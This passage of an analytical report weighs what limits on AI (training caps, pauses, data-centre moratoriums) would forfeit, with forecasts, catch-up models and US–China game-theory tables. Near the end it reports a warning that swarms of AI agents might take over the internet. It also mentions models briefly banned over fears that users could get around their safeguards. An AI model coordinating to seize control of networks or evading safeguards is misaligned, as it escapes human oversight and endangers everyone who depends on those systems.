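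AI systems that do research could change the answer much more. Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability, which makes research more productive, which raises efficiency again. Progress accelerates if this further gain is more than 1 percent. They calculate that this requires each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so each 1 percent gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6 percent, and progress would fade if nothing else grew.

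The 9 percent figure is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports, and it appears to be rising. If it passed 15 percent, algorithmic progress could continue under a frozen compute budget. The cap would then forfeit much less value than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, but it would also protect people less. So opponents of a cap who expect AI to automate its own research soon have a weaker case that the cap would block better methods.

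Recent evidence on how much compute matters is mixed. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came without faster growth in training compute. A strictly proportional model would predict this only if experimental compute had grown faster. But at OpenAI, researchers' token use grew far more than the number of experiments they ran. A shortage of chips for experiments would explain that, as would other bottlenecks.

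Attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would help both sides of the debate over a compute cap, because they matter equally for estimating what a cap would forfeit and how long it would delay dangerous models.

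### A pause while chips accumulate

A pause can stop research completely and still have little effect on when distant milestones arrive, because developers may keep acquiring chips during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models this by making research speed proportional to research compute raised to a power ε, so doubling the compute less than doubles the speed when ε is below one. If compute grows at a rate G, research capacity grows at the rate γ = εG.

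γ is different from the growth of compute. In the paper's scenario, compute doubles every six months and ε is 0.5, so research capacity doubles only every twelve months. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), confirms this.

Each milestone takes a fixed amount of accumulated research. The amount a developer accumulates between the start and time t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1. A pause of length d at the start loses the first e^(γd) − 1 of it, and the developer has to make that up later. If the milestone was due at time t, it now arrives at time t′, where

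e^(γt′) = e^(γt) + e^(γd) − 1

Suppose research capacity grows fourfold a year, the pause lasts six months, and the milestone was due after 24 months. Capacity grows 16-fold over two years and doubles over six months, so the right-hand side is 16 + 2 − 1 = 17. The milestone arrives when capacity has grown 17-fold, which takes 24.5 months, so the six-month pause delays it by about half a month.

The pause costs so little because the first six months would have supplied only a fifteenth of the research needed. By the end of the second year, the developer does that much in about two weeks. Earlier milestones, and slower growth, give longer delays:

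| Milestone originally due after | Capacity grows fourfold a year | Capacity doubles each year | Capacity doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 months late | 4.4 months late | 6 months late |
| 12 months | 1.9 months late | 3.3 months late | 6 months late |
| 24 months | 0.5 months late | 1.7 months late | 6 months late |

The fourfold column is optimistic because, with ε at 0.5, fourfold growth would require a 16-fold increase in compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the delay to the 24-month milestone is about two months. The delay also depends on when the pause starts. Even with fourfold growth, a six-month pause that began a year in would delay that milestone by 1.9 months, because the months the developer lost would be more productive.

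The formula also assumes that the stock of chips grows as fast during the pause as it would have without one. Investors might instead stop buying chips they can't use for training, much as Bayesian Investor's model assumes. The formula also assumes that the developer can use all the new chips as soon as the pause ends, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a large training run takes months however many chips are available. On the other hand, the formula assumes that all capability research stops. If the pause covered only large training runs, work on methods would continue and the delay would be even shorter.

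If these assumptions are roughly right, even a pause that blocks research on methods forfeits most of the methods' value only briefly. The loss is largest during the pause and shortly afterwards, when the developer is up to six months behind, and then it shrinks. An opponent who thinks scaling has stalled can't show that a short pause would cause an enormous loss just by pointing out that it also stops research.

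A pause in research may also delay AI less than its supporters hope. If the milestone they fear is two years away, a six-month pause may postpone it by only a few weeks, and the developer will then pass through the preceding stages faster than it otherwise would have. The benefit would have to come mainly from safety work done during the pause. To postpone the milestone for long, a law would also have to slow the growth in the stock of chips, and would then work much like a cap on total compute.

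## The value of existing models and of continued investment

AI could change the economy a great deal even if no developer ever trained a better model. Firms need years to find uses for a new technology, retrain their staff and rearrange their work, and most have barely begun to do this with AI. If most of the gains still to come are from putting existing models to use, then scaling could have stalled and some limits on AI would still forfeit enormous value.

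AI could be used much more widely than it is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms use it on few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that, for the tasks AI affects, workers or firms used it only about 10 percent of the time in mid-2026. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) quotes the lead author, Anton Korinek of Anthropic, as saying that even amazing AI won't have an economic impact if nobody uses it.

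### Limits on training and limits on use

The deployment argument works only against laws that restrict use. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, who favours a slowdown, points out that a cap on new training runs leaves existing models in use, and that businesses could go on finding new uses for them.

Other laws would reduce deployment value in different ways:

| Law | What happens to existing models | Deployment value forfeited |
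|---|---|---|
| Cap on new training runs | People keep using them | None directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Released models apparently stay, but nobody may fine-tune the largest ones | Whatever depends on adapting those models |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | Nobody may use models above 10^24 FLOP | All the value of those models |
| Moratorium on data centres | People keep using them within existing capacity | Any growth in use that needs more capacity |
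| Cap on a developer's total compute | Customers' queries compete with training and research | Depends on how the developer divides its allowance |

A moratorium on new data centres could forfeit a lot of value even if scaling had completely stalled. Suppose existing capacity supports $200 billion of value a year, and full adoption of the same models would bring five times as much value and need five times the capacity. The moratorium would then forfeit up to $800 billion a year.

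Cheaper inference would reduce that loss. The economist Servaas Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, reports that the price of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. If the computation per token fell as fast as the price, the same data centres could supply 50 times as many tokens. But Storm also reports that a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 in 2025, a hundredfold increase that more than cancels the saving. Much of that growth came from models that write out their reasoning, so it might slow if the models stopped changing.

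Opponents of a training cap can reply that developers train and run models as one business, using the same chips and relying on the same investors. Those investors may be subsidizing services now because they hope to own better models later. By Storm's count, only 5 percent of OpenAI's users pay for a subscription. If a cap ended the investors' hopes, developers might raise prices or end free services, and fewer people would use the existing models.

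A cap would also push prices down, because developers would save the cost of training and could use the chips for customers, as Bayesian Investor expects. And if scaling has stalled, investors will lose hope once they notice, even without a law, so the cap would only make prices rise sooner.

Another reply is that some valuable uses have to wait for more reliable models, since a small improvement in reliability per step can make a much longer job possible. A bank won't let a model make payments unsupervised if it gets one in fifty wrong, however much experience the bank has with using it. This is a good objection to a training cap, but it assumes that the next models will be more reliable, so someone who thinks AI progress has stalled across the board can't use it.

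### What the growth forecasts assume

Several well-known forecasts of AI's effect on growth use essentially the same formula. They estimate *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital, so it rises when an economy produces more from the same inputs. Korinek and colleagues credit the economist Daron Acemoglu with this use of the formula and write it as

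gain in TFP ≈ s · m · d · a

Here s is labour's share of national income, and m is the share of labour's tasks that AI affects. The diffusion share, d, is how often people or firms use AI on those tasks, and a is the proportional saving each time they do. A saving raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of total spending. If a task takes 1 percent of all spending and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.3 percent.

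The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs of a 2024 paper by Acemoglu, a 2024 paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and the three-scenario paper by Korinek and colleagues.

| Forecast | Labour share (s) | Tasks affected (m) | Diffusion (d) | Saving (a) | TFP gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 53.5% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
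| Aghion and Bunel | 57% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Substantial | 60% | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
| Extreme | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

The papers' definitions differ a little. The first two papers define d as the share of exposed tasks that firms would find profitable to automate. Korinek and colleagues give savings as logarithms, so a saving of 0.45 means a worker or machine with AI is 57 percent more productive at the task.

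Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the gain is about ten times Acemoglu's because their inputs differ by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to about ten. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, Acemoglu's gain would be worth about $200 billion a year after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's about $2 trillion.

The input m shows roughly how capable AI must be for each forecast to hold, though none of the inputs directly measures how good future models will be. Korinek and colleagues describe 20 percent as the low end of published ratings of what language models can feasibly do. Acemoglu's forecast therefore requires little progress beyond existing models, so someone who thinks scaling has stalled can cite it. But it is the smallest of the five forecasts, and a cap on training would forfeit only part of the gain it predicts.

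Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent is more than the extreme scenario assumes and close to Korinek and colleagues' ceiling of 62 percent, which represents all cognitive work. People disagree about whether existing models could be useful across nearly all such work, so this forecast doesn't fit easily with a stall.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for the United States in 2030, which co-author Peter McCrory calls "not predetermined". GDP is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one. GDP rises more than total factor productivity because firms also add capital, such as chips and buildings. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives GDP in the three scenarios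 as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. AI therefore adds about $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion a year.

Anthropic, which published this work, sells AI and so benefits when people expect AI to be valuable. Several outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

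The scenarios also differ in who gains. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 12 percent, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would without AI. A limit that prevented that scenario would forfeit the $10.9 trillion, but most workers in cognitive jobs might be better off.

### Whether the largest forecasts need better models

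The formula makes it possible to separate wider use from better models. Korinek and colleagues start every scenario in mid-2026 with m at 14 percent and d at 10 percent, and with a at 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 depending on the scenario. Suppose that a stall froze m and a at those values, while use spread as fast as each scenario assumes:

| Scenario | TFP gain by 2030 as assumed | TFP gain with m and a frozen | Share that remains |
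|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Substantial | 3.2% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Extreme | 14.4% | 2.3% | 16% |

(These figures come from the approximate formula, so those for the two larger scenarios differ slightly from the published results.)

The 1.2 percent in the second row is worth about $400 billion a year, all from existing models. By the same formula, about a quarter of that gain has already arrived. A law that froze AI use at its present level would forfeit the rest, whether or not scaling has stalled. The deployment argument therefore has merit, but the gain from existing models is only a small part of what the largest forecasts predict.

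The frozen column may be too low. The researchers estimate *m* from how people use Anthropic's Claude models and count assistance as half, and they call the result conservative. By some feasibility ratings, language models could help with about half of all tasks. If people found all those uses without any better model, *m* would reach 50 percent. With the extreme scenario's 60 percent diffusion and *a* still at 0.45, TFP would then rise by 8.1 percent, more than half of the extreme scenario's gain.

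To get the rest, *a* would have to rise from 0.45 to 0.80. People might achieve some of that increase by learning to use existing models better. The researchers cite an estimated saving of 1.6, based on conversations with Claude, which is about four times what field trials have found. If the trials measured beginners' results, more experienced users may close part of the gap. The estimate from conversations may also be too high, for instance because it leaves out the time people spend checking the output.

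On the other hand, the figures in the frozen column may be too high, because they are based on the assumption that firms would adopt stalled models as quickly as improving ones. A model that needs less checking and reorganisation is easier to adopt, so a stall might also slow adoption.

Anthropic says that its extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in October that the $44 trillion figure was "implicated by the technology continuing to get better". Someone who believes that AI has stopped improving therefore can't cite that figure as the value that limits would forfeit. They can claim at most something like the value in the frozen column, and only when arguing against a law that restricts use.

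Today's models may supply as little as a sixth of the productivity gain in the extreme scenario, so supporters of a training cap who expect changes on that scale can't take much comfort from them either.

### Bottlenecks and the comparison with electricity

Even people who expect very capable AI disagree about how much growth it would bring. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, up from about 2 percent now. They consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely. Dario Amodei has mentioned 10 to 15 percent, and the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has mentioned 30 percent or more. An Anthropic researcher has advised people to expect years in the 2030s in which the economy doubles.

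Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what it automates. Firms must find buyers for the output and invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much value. And AI must automate research so thoroughly that technology advances explosively. Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

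They also recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Income doubles in 15 years at 4.7 percent a year but rises by about 35 percent at 2 percent, so their baseline is already a very large gain. But they assume that AI will continue to become much more capable, and they think an explosion in its abilities has begun. Someone who makes the stall claim therefore can't use even this more cautious figure. That person could cite the bottlenecks Moll and Imas describe as a reason to think the next models will add little value, but this would also weaken the cost claim.

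Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation with a severe bottleneck. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but GDP rises by only 19 percent over a few decades because the tasks AI can't do still limit production. Similarly, a builder with unlimited free architects can't finish more houses without more bricklayers.

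A standard production function shows how strongly the answer depends on this assumption. If AI makes a share x of inputs unlimited and the other inputs stay the same, output rises by a factor of

(1 − x)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. With x at one half, output rises by 19 percent if σ is 0.2 and doubles if σ is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* takes the optimistic side and reports that, in simulations, such bottlenecks restrained growth even less than its researchers had expected. Economists' estimates of σ vary widely, so nobody can rule out either answer.

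Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but much of later progress depended on it. They argue that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth at least tenfold and so account for nearly all of it. They conclude that stopping AI would then amount to stopping technology in general. Simple growth models often predict explosive growth once machines can do most or all of the work.

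This comparison works only if AI keeps improving until it can do nearly any job, so someone who thinks AI has stalled can't use it. In 1880 hardly anyone had electric light, and halting development then would have left little to deploy. A closer comparison for a technology that has stopped improving but that most firms have yet to adopt is a ban on larger generators while factories were still replacing steam engines with electric motors. The factories would still have had decades of gains to come.

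One reply to the comparison is that economic growth would still pass 5 percent a year if AI's general intelligence stopped rising in 2027, because engineers would adapt existing models to robots. An opponent of a pause who draws the comparison is very sceptical, and points out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of chips, which would also make robots more expensive to train. The disagreement is partly about what a pause would cover, since a halt to larger language models would forfeit less if engineers could still train robots freely.

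### Slow adoption and access to models

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their distinction between AI methods, the applications developers build from them, and adoption, which proceed at different speeds. New methods may appear within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the broader effects to take decades because organisations and people change slowly.

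They also oppose policies that restrict access to powerful models. They think such restrictions would be hard for governments to enforce, would concentrate AI in a few hands, and would leave society more fragile. They prefer measures that make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. Their objection doesn't depend on how fast models improve, so it could hold even if scaling had stalled.

A short cap on training would forfeit less now than after firms have adopted AI widely, because a better model adds little value while few people use it. The terms in the formula multiply, so the gain from a better model is proportional to diffusion. Suppose a new generation of models raised m from 14 to 20 percent, with a at 0.35. TFP would rise by about 0.13 percent at 10 percent diffusion and 0.76 percent at 60 percent diffusion.

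A restriction on access lowers d itself and so reduces the value of every model, old or new. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow therefore has a good reason to object to limits on use, but a weaker reason to object to a short cap on training.

### Investment and the risk of recession

The argument that limits on AI would forfeit value can also rest on the money companies spend building AI, not only on what AI produces. Construction firms, power suppliers and chip makers earn this money whatever the finished data centres can do, so a limit could harm the economy immediately.

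NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI-related investment probably accounted for half of the roughly 2 percent growth in American GDP over the previous year. It also says that analysts expect Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to Storm, David Sacks said in late 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. "We can’t afford to go backwards," Sacks added, though he later said he opposed bailing out individual AI companies.

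AI investment adds to economic growth only while it keeps rising. In a $30 trillion economy, it adds one percentage point of growth only if it is $300 billion higher than the year before. If companies spent exactly $1 trillion on AI every year, that spending would contribute nothing to growth. Avoiding a limit on AI therefore wouldn't be enough to preserve the one-point contribution, which will shrink once spending levels off.

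When an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, statisticians count the purchase as investment but subtract it again as an import. Losing that purchase would mainly hurt Taiwan, so a fall in AI investment can reduce American GDP by much less than the fall in spending.

EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the research firm Capital Economics expects an AI pullback to have a fairly mild effect. In November 2026 its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated that a pullback could take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, or about $90 billion in a $30 trillion economy. His colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services holds up. Data centres take a long time to build, so companies would have reason to finish the ones they have started, and the technology industry has hired few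 people it might have to lay off.

Brown's reasoning applies better to a training cap than to a moratorium on data centres. If the law stopped construction, companies couldn't finish their projects, and spending would drop more suddenly. He also lists falling share prices as a risk, because households spend less when their investments lose value. The S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion since late 2022, mostly from companies that depend on AI, so Sacks's warning about a recession isn't absurd. The mild estimate depends on nothing worse happening in the markets.

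A real stall would endanger this spending with or without a limit. Storm argues that the industry is betting on ever larger models, that the bet is failing, and that the boom is a bubble that will burst. His premise looks weaker now that the models of 2026 have shown large gains, but his conclusion follows from it. If investors are paying for better models and scaling can't provide them, they will stop paying.

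Financial analysts already discuss how stock prices and AI investment could fall without any new law. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo Global Management, wrote in August 2026 that the Nasdaq 100 index could drop by as much as half if AI's returns don't justify the spending. NDTV reports that investors were growing nervous before AI executives called for a slowdown in September. Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to decline in 2028. If a limit took effect in 2028, people might blame it for a decline that would have happened anyway.

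Someone who thinks scaling has stalled therefore has to explain why investment would continue without a limit. They might say that companies need the data centres to serve growing demand for existing models. That is plausible, but a cap on training would leave this demand in place, so it could explain a large loss only from limits on use or construction. Or they might say that investors haven't noticed the stall yet. In that case a limit would bring the slump in investment forward, perhaps by a year or two, and save money that investors would otherwise have wasted.

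An early slump can still do harm, because a sudden fall in spending puts people out of work and some of them take years to recover. That is a reason to introduce a limit gradually, or to support workers while it takes effect, but not to keep building data centres indefinitely for models that will never repay the cost.

Spending also doesn't measure benefit, since GDP counts a data centre at its construction cost even if nobody ever uses it. When construction stops, the economy loses output if the engineers, electricity and capital involved sit idle, but much of that loss disappears if other companies use them. NDTV notes that interest rates on ten-year government bonds recently passed 5 percent for the first time since 2007. If AI companies borrowed less, other borrowers might find it cheaper to build houses or factories.

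When a limit prevents an investment, the loss is the value of what the investment would have produced minus the value of the same resources in other uses. Suppose $1 trillion of data centres would provide services worth $1.5 trillion over their lifetime, and the resources would be worth $1 trillion to other companies. A limit that stopped the project would then forfeit $0.5 trillion. Adding the investment to the value of the services would wrongly put the loss at $2.5 trillion. If the services would be worth only $0.4 trillion because better models never arrived, the limit would save $0.6 trillion.

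## Rivalry with China and the value of being ahead

A limit on AI can hurt a country even if its own models would hardly have improved without one, because a rival that keeps training may take the lead. Many opponents of limits care more about who leads than about what the models can do. Donald Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" in September 2026 when he rejected calls from AI executives to slow down, as Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

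We can split the value that country A gets from AI into two parts:

V_A = f(F_A) + g(F_A − F_B)

F_A and F_B are the capabilities of the two countries' best models. The function f gives absolute value, such as better medicine or cheaper software, while g gives positional value, which depends only on the gap between F_A and F_B. If g rises steeply near zero, a small gain in capability can be worth a great deal when it determines which country leads, even if f hardly changes. The argument that a limit forfeits little value omits g, because its third premise covers only the value of the capability that the limit prevents.

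An opponent of limits can therefore accept a stall and still expect a large loss. But if a stall means extra compute brings China little too, China could catch up with a United States that had stopped but couldn't get far ahead. The United States would lose roughly the value of its present lead, so the opponent has to explain what that lead is worth.

### What a lead could win

The most ambitious claim about the value of being ahead is that the leader gains a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei argued for export controls on chips in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, he wanted to stop China from taking "a commanding lead on the global stage, not just for AI but for everything".

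People who expect such a prize usually think that AI will learn to improve itself. In a November 2026 column in Mint, a former governor of India's central bank doubts the common belief that the first company with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. Companies hire one another's staff and have regularly overtaken the leader, so the winner's lead might last only a month or two.

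Either way, AI can give a country a decisive advantage only if it keeps improving rapidly, so someone who thinks it has stopped improving can't use that advantage as an argument against limits. They could consistently say that only the gains from bigger training runs have stalled, and that better methods will start the self-improvement. But a cap on the size of single training runs would leave most research on methods legal, so it might not stop the country from gaining the advantage.

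The United States and China could compete for AI customers even if models stopped improving. A stall would make their models more equal, and when models are about equally good, buyers choose by price and convenience. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes JPMorgan's view that the United States still leads in capability while China is "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution".

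A cap on training would not necessarily hurt American companies competing with China, since it would free money and chips for serving customers. A moratorium on data centres or a slow approval procedure for every release would hurt them. Even then, the country would lose the companies' profits, not all their sales revenue. The world would lose even less, since customers who switched to Chinese models would still be able to use AI.

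A small edge could also matter in war. If the side with the slightly better model wins 52 percent of engagements, each independent of the others, it has about a 66 percent chance of winning most of 101 engagements and about a 90 percent chance of winning most of 1,001. Such an edge is possible even if scaling has stalled, because an improvement too small for ordinary users to notice could still raise a side's win rate from 50 to 52 percent.

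To show that a better AI model gives a military advantage, someone would have to run exercises in which the two sides differ only in their models, and check that the advantage survives once the loser adapts. They would also have to show that armed forces adopt new models within months, since a six-month lead is of little use to a force that takes three years to adopt one. And the advantage would have to come from training runs that the law would forbid, not from better sensors or more copies of the same model. Governments would probably keep such results secret, so the public may never see them.

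Cyberattacks are the most plausible case, because an attacker can use a new model at once. Garekar writes that in June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban suggests that officials think today's models are dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't suggest that a slightly better model reliably beats a slightly worse one.

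### How large the lead is

Some estimates of the American lead measure performance, and others measure time. Qi, who writes for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the overall performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent. The Mint columnist says Chinese models have stayed a few months behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's judgement of four to eight months. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy, who works on open models at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, thinks his institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

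A model can be six months ahead of another and score only a few percent higher on some tests. Scores on Epoch's index rise 15 points a year, so a six-month lead is 7.5 points. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a lead that size means the leader's time horizon is 2.8 times as long. But the two models may score almost the same on tests that both have nearly mastered.

The conversion also shows how much a lead depends on continued progress. A six-month lead is worth whatever the leader gained in those six months. If American models had stopped improving half a year ago, a rival six months behind would have caught up by now, even without any law limiting American AI. Anyone who believes that progress at the frontier has stalled should therefore expect the American lead to disappear even without limits, and can't count all of it as a loss caused by them.

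Many people also attribute the lead to chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in AI and that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier models. This is a reason to restrict China's access to chips only if more compute still makes models more capable, or if China needs the chips to run models for customers.

In July 2026, Sacks cited a Chinese model to argue that regulation endangers America's lead. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had just released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the visible part of websites). It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a broader leaderboard at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes Sacks calling this "concerning". He complained that America was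 "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, and wrote that this "is how you lose the AI race".

Kimi K3 suggests that the American lead is small, at least in some kinds of work, but it is poor evidence that regulation shrinks the lead, because Moonshot caught up while American companies were free to train models of any size. Sacks can reply that regulation would shrink the lead further. This is plausible for rules on data centres and for slow approvals, and it doesn't depend on scaling having stalled, which he has never claimed. But if Chinese companies can come this close to unrestricted competitors, the United States may not be able to keep a large lead under any policy.

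### Why followers converge on leaders

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will bring cheap models close to the best ones. Their "meek" developer trains on a fixed budget of $1,000, while the leader starts with the same budget and keeps increasing it.

They begin with a scaling law whose irreducible loss is 1.7:

L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

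Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 30 percent. Each year, a developer with a fixed budget gets an estimated 3.9 times as much effective compute as the year before, because a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows an estimated 14-fold.

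After t years, the difference in loss is

gap = 1070·C₀^(−0.155) · [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

where C₀ is the compute that both start with. As percentages of the reducible loss at the start, the formula gives:

| Years | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The leader's advantage grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader has hardly any reducible loss left to remove and the follower still has plenty. After ten years the leader spends over 300,000 times as much as the follower, but its advantage is less than half of what it was at the peak. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

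The calculation assumes that followers get every new algorithm as soon as the leader does, so secrecy would slow convergence. When Gundlach and colleagues translate loss into benchmark scores, the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. In their data, the best model that costs $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has come close to the best model at any price, but when they compare models by number of parameters, the gap seems constant or even growing.

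Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether convergence holds for models that learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, since these can go beyond imitating human text. It also may not hold in direct contests, where a small advantage can be decisive, as when a slightly faster runner wins nearly every race, so the military argument could still stand.

If they are right about the rest, a lead is worth less than the spending on it suggests. They doubt that any country or company could keep a large advantage just by having more capital. This is a problem for opponents of limits who use both diminishing returns and the race argument, because if the next tenfold increase in compute brings little improvement, it also brings only a small lead.

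The other consequence, which helps the opponent, is that the leader in the table stays ahead only by spending more every year. If it stops, the follower soon gets so close that few users would notice the gap. China isn't on a fixed budget, either. A rival with a third of the leader's effective compute, growing 14-fold a year, would take five months to fully match a leader whose effective compute had stopped growing.

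A halted leader may have somewhat longer than that. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If learning from the leader contributes u times as much as the follower's own research when the leader halts, the leader stays ahead for

(1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

times its original lead. With u at 3.9, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. Gan derives u from a catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had proposed, so the 12 months is an assumption and not a finding. A follower that relies entirely on its own research and has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

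### Limits on one country and limits on both

The report has so far assumed that only one country stops. To see how much that matters, suppose two countries, A and B, have equally good AI. All the numbers in this example are invented. A limit costs the country that adopts it $14 billion a year in lost capability. This is the earlier figure for a two-year cap with b at $10 billion, the value that fits a stall. If only one country adopts a limit, it also loses $100 billion a year of positional value to the other. Each country's limit spares both of them $20 billion a year of expected harm.

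| | A's lost capability | A's position | Harm A avoids | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limits AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A does | −14 | −100 | +20 | −94 | +120 |
| Only B does | 0 | +100 | +20 | +120 | −94 |
| Both do | −14 | 0 | +40 | +26 | +26 |

Someone in country A who opposes limits and thinks scaling has stalled can consistently say that a limit on A alone would forfeit $114 billion a year. If both countries keep the limit, A has no positional loss and forfeits only $14 billion a year. The race argument is therefore an argument against one-sided limits. It also depends on how much a lead is worth. If a lead were worth less than $6 billion a year, A would gain by limiting itself even if B did nothing.

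With the transfer at $100 billion, each country does $94 billion better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get nothing, although each would get $26 billion if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A might sign an agreement to stop if it trusted B enough, because signing and complying is better for A than having no agreement if B is at least 78 percent likely to comply (94/120).

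Inspections reduce the need for trust. Suppose inspectors discover cheating a fifth of the way through the year and the honest country resumes at once, so neither country gains or loses for the rest of the year. The honest country then loses about $19 billion instead of $94 billion, and needs to be only 42 percent confident that the other will comply. The cheating country gains $24 billion instead of $120 billion, which is less than it would gain by complying.

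The zero in the table assumes that both countries are content with their positions. A country that is behind but expects to take the lead would lose that chance under a freeze. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Smaller companies make the same complaint about a freeze at home. Bellamy told NPR that whoever had the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market.

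### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump called the fears a hoax and said that America was leading China and that he wanted to "keep it that way". On 15 September, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. None of these arguments depends on AI scaling having stalled.

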